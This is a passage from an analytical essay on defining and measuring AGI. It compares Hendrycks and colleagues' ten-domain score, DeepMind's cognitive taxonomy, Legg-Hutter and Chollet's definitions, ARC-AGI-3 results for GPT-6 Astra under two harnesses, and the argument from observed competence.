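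The scoring system is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can run the tests by hand and switch to better ones as they appear. This makes the system harder to train for and slower to go out of date, but it also means two graders can give the same model different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

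### How the points add up

A model earns points by reaching set thresholds. On Raven's matrices, it gets no points for scoring below the median of a human comparison group, one for reaching the median, and two for reaching the 90th percentile. It takes the test once in words and once in pictures, so it can earn up to four points. In science, it earns both available points by getting top marks in the American Advanced Placement exams for any two of physics, chemistry and biology.

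The total is therefore a version of the capped mean from the previous section, so a model that solves a famous open problem scores no higher in mathematics than GPT-5 did.

A full score is also a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, rather than someone with a college degree. By definition, only about one person in ten in the comparison group reaches the 90th percentile on the matrices. Another three points, which they justify as a rough measure of the ability to turn ideas into pictures, are for generating images and short videos, including one of a grizzly bear catching a fish. No graduate can do this without a camera or software. Most graduates would therefore score below 100%, though the paper gives no total for any actual group of them. GPT-5 scored 57%,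 but the gap between it and a typical graduate is probably smaller than 43 points.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. At least 12 of those points came from handling pictures and sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not do: six in auditory processing, four in visual processing and two in working memory. Another seven came from reasoning and six from mathematics. Scores for long-term memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change. GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, and GPT-5 only in long-term memory storage.

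Several of GPT-5's middling scores also combine points for some skills with zeros for others. All four of its points for memory retrieval are for fluency, such as listing ideas quickly, and it earned none of the four available for avoiding invented facts. It got its three points for speed by reading, writing and calculating quickly, and failed the other seven speed tests. It earned nothing for visual reasoning, which includes rotating shapes in the mind and reading charts. The total score doesn't show that GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but failed a set of tests that included telling the time from a clock face.

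Nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same two scores. The 57% therefore describes a 2025 model and is a year out of date as evidence about Astra.

Newer models would very likely score higher. GPT-5 got no credit for adapting to changing rules. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this ability to the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, on which Astra did well in September with one harness and less well with another. In the spring, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score above 57% with a good harness, improving especially in memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain.

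Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, argues with Hiscott in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that mostly ordinary research and engineering will close the rest of the gap. Khoja gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. However, a system at 95% could still lack half of any one domain, and if the missing half were in memory storage, many people would hesitate to call it AGI.

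### How long context and search can hide weak memory

GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, even though someone can paste a whole report into a chat and get good answers about its last page. The report sits in the model's context window, the text it can take in at one time, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as working memory. To test long-term storage, they start a new session after the AI has had two days' or a week's worth of other experience, and they switch off external tools such as web search. For example, a tester might tell the AI to always use the Oxford comma and check a week later whether it still does so unprompted, or teach it an invented cipher and ask for a message in that cipher two days later.

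"A Definition of AGI" uses the phrase "capability contortions" for using an AI system's strengths to cover for its weaknesses. For example, a programmer who wants help with a large project can load all the code into the context window every time, and the model will seem to know the project. This is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and stops working when a task builds up weeks of history.

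Web search hides two other weaknesses in AI models. They can't reliably recall facts from their training, such as the date of the Congress of Vienna, so they look them up. They also have no lasting record of their own experience, and a web search won't show, for example, that a user changed jobs last week. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this second weakness more serious. They argue that people who mistake these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

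Another workaround is a harness that writes notes to a file at the end of each session and shows them to the model at the start of the next. If these notes counted as memory and worked perfectly, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 67% without any change to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not count a separate notes file, because they rule out external tools. The solution they have in mind is a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) as the model gains experience. But they do not say exactly what separates an external tool from the system being scored.

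The case for excluding notes is weakest for simple facts, because a user who always gets the right phone number has little reason to care whether the assistant keeps it in a file. The case is stronger for things that are hard to write down or to look up at the right moment, such as what a client's silence usually means, or which of last month's failures resembles today's. An employee who had to relearn the job from a diary every morning would be slower and worse at it than one who remembered it. A good test of long-term memory would include both kinds of knowledge, but the published examples tend to be facts, preferences and procedures, which are well suited to a notes file.

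### What the weights do

Hendrycks and colleagues give the ten domains equal weight, both to reward breadth and because nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on many other mental tests, which might justify giving it extra weight, but the same link may not exist in AI systems. The researchers concede that other weightings could be reasonable.

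It is easy to check how much this choice matters. If *x* is the share of the available points that a model earns in a domain, and *w* is that domain's weight, the total is the weighted average

T = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀).

When each ability has a weight of 10, GPT-5's total is 57/100. GPT-5 scores zero on long-term memory storage, so doubling that ability's weight to 20 lowers its total to 57/110, or about 52%. GPT-4's total falls from 27% to about 25%. Leaving memory storage out instead raises GPT-5's total to 57/90, or about 63%.

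Doubling or dropping this one domain therefore moves the total by only five or six points. Choosing a different set of domains can move it much further. GPT-5 scores 29 out of 30 (about 97%) on general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 28 out of 70 (40%) on the other seven domains. People who use a chatbot for essays and homework see how it performs in the first three, which may be part of why claims of AGI seem obvious to some people.

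The weights inside each domain are harder to defend. Planning, which the paper tests partly with trips that have to fit flights and meetings, is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer and half as much as reaction times. These weights come from dividing each domain's ten points among its parts, but few people would choose them if asked which abilities make a mind general.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and it would then have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. If this comparison is right, adding up the points is the wrong rule, because an engine with nine excellent parts and no fuel pump doesn't produce 90% of its power. The ten separate scores are much better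 evidence than the total, though most people quote the total.

### Google DeepMind's procedure

Burnell and colleagues list the work of Hendrycks's group among several earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, and complain that existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human thought or compare machines with people robustly enough. The complaint about comparisons with people is largely fair. Some pass marks in the 2025 system come from measured human performance, such as the requirement to get fewer than 5.83% of words wrong when transcribing clear speech. Others, such as 80% on the clock-reading benchmark, look like round numbers someone chose.

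Their own taxonomy also has ten parts, but it divides the mind differently. It treats attention, metacognition, executive functions and social cognition as separate faculties, whereas the 2025 system spreads social skills across its domains, placing emotional expressions under vision and guessing what others believe under reasoning. The taxonomy has no separate faculty for mathematics or reading. It also separates learning from memory, so forgetting a new fact a week after taking it in counts as a failure of memory rather than learning. Memory includes remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop, and discarding outdated information. Speed is not one of the ten because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

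Their procedure has three stages. First, the system attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks must be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent body should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores. Some should be easy for people but hard for AI. Second, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Third, the testers compare the system's results with the adults' to produce the percentile profile described earlier.

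GPT-5's seven out of ten for reasoning records which pass marks it cleared, whereas a result at the 70th percentile under DeepMind's procedure would mean that it reasoned better than 70% of the adults tested. That is much closer to what people mean by "human level". DeepMind's procedure produces no overall total, so nobody has to decide whether attention matters more than memory, but testers still have to decide how to combine many tasks into one score for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues leave the method open, but suggest that a statistical model which estimates a system's ability from its pattern of answers could be more informative than pooling the results.

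They also ask testers to estimate how uncertain each score is. The tasks may be too few or too similar, or may measure something other than the intended faculty, and a model may give very different answers when it repeats the same task. This inconsistency matters most for long tasks, where one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. The published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 have no margins of error.

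DeepMind's procedure has not yet produced a result. The profiles in the paper belong to three invented systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good tests of other faculties are public, so models may have seen the answers. Burnell and colleagues announced the framework alongside a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, to build the missing tests. Until good tests exist and people have taken them, the procedure cannot show whether Astra or any other model is AGI.

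The two groups would probably also disagree about the notes file. DeepMind's taxonomy covers what a system can do rather than how it does it, and explicitly leaves open how a memory should work. A notes file built into the system would therefore count. The human participants would need the same tools, and a person with a notebook can also recall a phone number perfectly after two days. The test would be fair to both sides, but it would measure how well they keep and use notes more than how well they remember.

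### Whether human tests work on machines

Both methods rely on knowledge about people, so their tests may not be informative about machines. Psychologists can learn a lot from a short test because human abilities are correlated. Someone who writes a clear essay can almost certainly count the letters in a word, so there is no need to test both. GPT-4, however, earned full marks for writing and none for letter tasks. It received text as tokens, which are chunks of several letters, and so had trouble with individual letters. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics but cannot store a memory, a combination that would suggest a brain injury in a person.

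Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reply to part of this objection. They treat a score on Raven's matrices as a measure of abstract reasoning only and test the other abilities separately, whereas a psychologist might take a person's high score as evidence of general intelligence. They also cite two 2024 studies which found that many abilities of AI systems rise with the computing power used in training. This suggests that abilities are somewhat linked in machines too, but it only weakly supports scoring AI by the human set of abilities, because larger models could be better at almost everything and still have a pattern of weaknesses quite unlike a person's.

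Testing ten domains separately doesn't fully solve the problem, which recurs within each domain. An Advanced Placement biology exam tests a sample of what a pupil knows. We trust a top mark because a pupil who can answer those questions can usually answer similar ones, but a model that saw near-copies of the exam questions in training might not be able to. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want testers to rephrase questions and check for memorisation, and they usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for the points. These precautions are sensible, but they make the result depend on how hard the grader looks for failures.

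Scoring a machine against a list of human abilities can also underrate it. The machine may have an ability that isn't on the list, or may do a job well without an ability that people need for it. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will turn out to be irrelevant to artificial systems, and point out that some systems can already perceive the world by lidar, which measures distance with laser light and has no human equivalent. For this reason, they call their taxonomy a starting point. A list of human abilities is still the right standard for judging whether a system has the abilities of a person, but it is a poorer guide to what the system could do in its own way.

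### What a full score might leave out

Todd guesses that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. His examples of things that current systems do worse than almost all people include managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and running a vending machine when a customer is trying to cheat them. The ten domains test only parts of these jobs. A system could plan a trip, remember a conversation from last week and guess what someone else believes, but still fail to manage the contractor, for example by paying for the work before it was finished.

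A post on the forum LessWrong, *a bad definition of agi*, published the week after the paper came out, makes the related complaint that the paper promises a definition but supplies a test. The difference matters if a system meets one but not the other. Suppose a system scored 100% but could not get a bathroom decorated. It would be AGI by the score, but not by the sentence about matching the versatility of a well-educated adult, since most such adults can manage a decorator. Hendrycks and colleagues state that 100% signifies AGI, but they admit that their conception of intelligence is not exhaustive. The sentence should take priority, because people need some idea of what the test is for to recognise a gap in it and add tasks to fill it.

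Their main reply is that they set out to measure core mental abilities, and that the score does not directly predict which jobs AI will automate. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. They also don't accept profit as a sign of AGI, since the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. The main reply is reasonable where a job requires specialist knowledge, but less convincing for the decorator, because managing a decorator takes no special training. Burnell and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by treating two kinds of test as complementary. Tests of mental abilities can help explain why a system fails, and tests of whole tasks can help people decide whether to use it for a particular job.

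## Testing whether a system can learn something new

On one view, intelligence is the ability to cope with new situations, and the skills a person or machine already has are only its results. For example, most people who manage a decorator have had little practice at it, and they learn as they go what to ask, when to pay and how to judge the work. This view of intelligence is older than AI. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, who called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and adds that people are more likely to call a child gifted for learning fast than for knowing many facts.

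### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter turned a version of this idea into mathematics in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In their theory an agent is anything that chooses actions in an environment, sees what happens and receives rewards. Its intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from what it has seen so far.
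- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to learn from what it sees, and a fixed routine does badly. The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of program needed to describe it, so simpler environments count more. Perfect play in one environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore counts as much as perfect play in 1,024 environments that take 20 bits each.

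No computer can calculate this score exactly. To find K(μ), it would have to try every shorter program and check whether any of them simulates the environment. Some of those programs never stop, and no general procedure can tell which ones. The score also sums over infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that a computer can only approach the true value, which makes it hard to build a practical test. They built a prototype from an approximation and used it to score several artificial agents.

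Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection is reasonable, because the situations people care about, such as running a hospital, are not especially short to describe.

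The formula also doesn't measure how an agent acquired its skill. An agent whose makers had built in the right moves for millions of simple environments would score well without learning much.

### Chollet's efficiency

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (what it practised on) and how far the new tasks differ from anything it has met. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn to draft equally good tenancy agreements, one from three examples and the other from three million. The first is more intelligent by this definition, even though both are equally skilled.

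He controls for priors and experience because, with unlimited training data or unlimited knowledge built in by hand, a system can become very good at any number of tasks and still be unable to handle a task slightly different from them. A high exam score then reflects how much its developers prepared it. This is a serious problem for the scoring system of Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives a model the same points however it acquired an ability.

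Intelligence probably involves more than efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, supports his definition but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. A retired judge who learns new software slowly may still reason superbly about a case. But someone who could never learn anything new would hardly count as generally intelligent, so the ability to learn seems necessary even if it isn't sufficient.

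### From grid puzzles to games

Chollet's formal definition also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it either. As a practical substitute, he published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, so people needed about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds.

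Both versions eventually developed the problem they were meant to avoid, which is that models can practise for the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, describes how in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for the third version. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers by computer and train on the solutions, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

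ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games that nobody had seen before. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move and sometimes click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A player might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, and guess that the block has to reach a certain corner. In later levels, players have to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

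The designers kept out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. The designers also checked that random play would almost never solve any level after the first. They published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden. Half of the hidden games, the semi-private set, are for testing commercial models, and the rest are for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and work differently, so training on the public set is less useful.

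### What counts as human level

The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to play for 90 minutes, with a bonus for each game they solved. 486 people tried 414 candidate games, and half of their attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark if at least two of them finished every level.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the estimate is plausible because people who gave up on a level would get nothing for it.

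The benchmark compares an AI with the people who succeeded. For each level, the baseline *h* is the number of actions taken by the player in the middle of those who completed it, or just above the middle if there are an even number. If the AI completes the level in *a* actions, it scores

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 40. Its efficiency is 20/40, or one half, and squaring that gives a score of 25%. At 100 actions it would score 4%, and the testers would then stop the run, because they allow only five times the human number. The square makes it expensive to try everything. An AI that beats people can earn at most 115% for a level, so one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. (The paper prints the formula with the square outside the cap, but its text and the official scorer, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it, put the cap on the final score. The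 two versions differ only when the AI is faster than people.)

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. If the AI matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

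Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can think between moves for any length of time and at any cost without penalty. This is sensible if the aim is to measure how much experience a system needs, but it leaves out other kinds of efficiency.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

The best scores on the semi-private games rose very quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
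| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The first score comes from the April revision of the technical paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports the original scores, led by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%. The March rules compared models with the second-best of ten players and gave no extra credit for beating that player. Every model scored below 1% in both versions.

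ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both of Astra's scores and compares the number of actions it took with a human baseline. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This surprised the testers, who had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. They found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

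Astra was much less efficient than people when measured by cost. Its two best runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000, or roughly $475 and $340 for each of the 55 games. A human tester cost less than $18 a game, including the bonus for solving it.

Research since then has mostly used the public games because, as *Schema* (2026) notes, most academics don't have access to the hidden ones. *VISTA* tests a harness that works with images, and *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares different kinds of harnesses, both on all 25 public games. Their scores can't be compared with Astra's, because the public games are easier and anyone can design a harness around them.

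### Whose memory is it?

Astra's two scores differ by 37 points because of what information carried over from one move to the next. For each move, the testing software sends the model the current picture and some record of the game, and the model replies with an action. A language model doesn't retain earlier requests, so the software has to resend any information from them that the model is to use.

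The Standard harness gives the model back the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning, which outsiders can't read, and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation to fit the context window. Playing without these features is a little like playing chess by post with a record of the moves and a few notes, but no memory of the plan behind them.

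OpenAI had raised the problem in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The company found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost track of what it had already tried. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to about a sixth. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

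OpenAI argues that retained reasoning is part of the system being tested, because it trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way in ChatGPT. The comparison with people supports this, since the human testers could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next. Burnell and colleagues would also test the system as its makers built it.

Those who call the feature outside help can point to earlier harnesses on this benchmark. A team at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 with a few public games in mind. It raised the model's score from zero to 97.1% in a version of one game, but the score stayed at zero in another game. People had worked out the strategy in the harness, and it didn't transfer. ARC Prize made the same point by building a harness with as much human know-how as it could put in. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists that harness at 95.3%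 on the public games, a score that measures the designers' intelligence as much as the model's.

The Provider Adapter is different because it gives the model back its own earlier work. Chollet's standard in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* is about right. He rules out harnesses that someone made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the testers report the settings and the cost. Memory features don't guarantee success. In May, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a harness with memory and the ability to run code, to play the games, and it scored 5.2% on the public set.

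Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies, are harder to interpret.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the last row. With effort set to none, Astra in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. This shows that the harness mattered more than the effort setting, but not that the harness solved the games without the model. It's odd that retained reasoning would help so much when the model has been told not to reason. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but the gain at that setting may have come mainly from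 compaction.

There is still a good case for reporting the lower score. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that the adapter is proprietary and rival developers can't use it. Rivals can have equivalent features, but then differences in score may partly reflect differences in those features.

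The 99.9% is better evidence of whether Astra, as people use it, can learn an unfamiliar game. To see how much better Astra is than earlier models, we should compare its 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. Many reports compared 99.9% with 7.8% instead, and The Next Web admits that its own launch story did too. Even 62.7% is above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, and Astra got that score on the harder games.

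### Why a full score does not prove AGI

The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the benchmark, it said a full score would not prove that a system meets this definition, and it repeated this in September. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, so a system could learn all of them quickly and still be slow to learn how to calm an angry customer or run a laboratory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles.

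The games may also no longer have been new to the models. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games without seeing the hidden ones. According to The Decoder, Guanghan Ning checked for this with his private set of puzzle games, called Witness. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

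The same could be true of Astra, since OpenAI also had months to study the format. Chollet's 2019 objection would then apply again, except that the system would have practiced on thousands of similar games rather than on the test itself. A private benchmark can't fully prevent this, because outsiders don't know what a company trained on.

Astra's play is some evidence that it did more than recall. Its notes track where objects are, what each control does and which moves should come next, in a compact code it made up for each game. In a separate test where it could run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. It also checked its predictions against what it saw. A person who had played hundreds of puzzle games would bring similar habits to a new one, and we would still say they had learned the new game.

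### Should the sceptics change their minds?

Some people had treated the low scores as evidence that LLMs lack general intelligence. The foundation itself wrote in the spring that highly efficient adaptation was still well out of reach for machines, and that this was a key reason current models fell short of AGI. In July, Alberto asked in his newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* how a model could work on famous mathematical problems but solve fewer than one in ten games that he and his readers could beat fairly easily. (A score of 7.8% doesn't mean the model solved 7.8% of the games, because the score also depends on the number of actions.) He added that, on the trend, models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, and Astra did so in September with the Provider Adapter.

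Anyone who counted the failures as evidence has to count the success too, but the two needn't carry equal weight. A sceptic might think that a system with a general ability to learn would pass the test 90% of the time, and that one without it would pass 60% of the time because its makers can train it on similar games. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system has the ability by 90/60, or 1.5, while a failure divides them by 40/10, or 4. This sceptic can give a failure more weight than a pass without being inconsistent. The numbers are invented, but the same is true of any test that systems with the ability pass more often than systems without it, if a system without the ability is more likely to pass than a system with it is to fail.

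The position is honest only if the sceptic held it before the results came in. Someone who first said that no amount of training would enable an LLM to complete unfamiliar games, and who now says that the games prove nothing, has changed the test. They should give up the claim that these systems can't work out the rules of a new, self-contained problem, though they can reasonably still doubt abilities that the games didn't test.

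Critics who relied on other evidence have less to revise. Astra's results don't affect Walsh's prediction about things an eight-year-old can do or Halperin's experience with his playlists. Marcus and Brundage's list is a partial exception, because one of its tasks is to learn almost any new video game within hours. Success at that task looks more likely given Astra's results and OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. But a sequel has a lot in common with the original, and a turn-based game on a coloured grid is much simpler than most video games.

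### Learning that lasts

The most important ability the games leave out is continual learning, which means keeping what one learns and building on it over weeks or months of use. Hassabis gave its absence as one reason for saying that AGI has not arrived, and Forrester found that Astra lost what it had learned when a session ended.

ARC-AGI-3 can't detect that weakness. Its designers meant people to finish a game within about 20 minutes, and the Standard harness keeps notes only until the game ends. The designers also made the games as different from one another as they could, so even a system that remembered the first 50 perfectly would gain little on the next beyond general good habits. Before the launch, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed memory among the new abilities that the benchmark would require, but the designers finally set out to test only exploration, modelling, goal-setting and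 planning.

Compaction may not solve the problem. A summary can carry the rules of a puzzle through a few hundred moves, but summarizing six months of office work means deciding what to leave out, often before anyone knows what will matter. A fairer test would give a system related tasks over several weeks, such as keeping one small firm's accounts, and compare it each week with a fresh copy that hadn't seen the earlier work. If the experienced copy needed less help and made fewer mistakes, and the difference kept growing, it would be learning in the sense that matters for a job. If notes gave the fresh copy the same advantage, the distinction between learning and looking things up would matter less than critics suppose.

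Each game also has a set goal, which the player doesn't know at first, and the game shows when a level is complete. Much of what people do has no such signal. A researcher has to decide which question is worth asking, and a parent has to judge for years whether something is working. ARC Prize says it is looking at how to test open-ended innovation in its next benchmarks. Open-ended innovation will be harder to score, because the human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 depends on everyone trying to reach the same goal.

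*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes extending Chollet's measure beyond tasks that someone else has defined. Its version divides the competence a system gains by the total resources it uses, including data, energy, development and time, and multiplies the result by how well the system maintains itself. Counting energy and time would fix an omission in ARC-AGI-3, though someone would have to decide how many hours to count as equal to a unit of energy. The requirement that a system maintain itself is harder to justify as part of general intelligence, since a patient on life support can still learn a language.

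## The argument from observed competence

We decide that a new colleague is generally intelligent by talking to them and seeing how they work, without asking them to sit a test of mental abilities. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that we should judge LLMs in the same way, and that current ones are generally intelligent by that standard. The paper is a comment published in *Nature* in February by four San Diego academics: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

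They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, quotes their fuller version before attacking it. General intelligence needs breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

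1. We can't see other people's understanding. We credit them with general intelligence because it best explains what they say and do.
2. We should judge machines by the same standard, unless some difference between machines and people gives us a reason not to.
3. Current LLMs show breadth and depth comparable to those of individual people.
4. None of the known differences between LLMs and people gives us such a reason.
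5. So we should credit current LLMs with general intelligence too.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. If the milk is gone and there is a dirty glass in the sink, the best explanation is that someone drank the milk, although someone could have staged the scene. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the comment's view that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates".

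Some of the first readers on Daily Nous objected that the argument depends on behaviourism, roughly the view that having a mind is just a matter of behaving in certain ways. But the argument can treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence without equating the two, just as a doctor can infer an infection from a fever without thinking they are the same thing.

### What general intelligence does not require

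Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists four things that the comment says general intelligence does not require:

- Perfection: few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialism.
- Universal mastery: no individual can do every cognitive task.
- Likeness to humans: the human brain is only one way to build a mind.
- Superintelligence: a system doesn't have to exceed human ability.

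Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made a similar point about perfection in their 2023 Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the models of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by today's standards but was already a general-purpose machine.

No individual can master everything, so it is reasonable to excuse a system for failing at number theory. But this is a poor reason to excuse it for lacking something that almost every adult has, such as a memory that lasts from one day to the next. Legg's test for minimal AGI makes this distinction, and the comment's list does not.

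### Three tiers of evidence

The comment sorts the evidence into three increasingly demanding tiers.

| Tier | Examples of evidence | The comment's verdict on leading LLMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turing test | Basic literacy, adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed, since few humans meet it |

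Since February, AI may have reached the third tier in mathematics, if the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in September holds up.

The evidence comes from several systems, which weakens the argument. GPT-4.5 provided the headline result on the Turing test, whereas an enhanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to a commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a long discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. If a school's pupils include a violinist, a fluent French speaker and a champion runner, it doesn't follow that any one pupil is all three. A single recent model such as Astra could probably do most of what the first two tiers require, but the argument would be stronger if it gave the results of one named system.

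### The Turing test study

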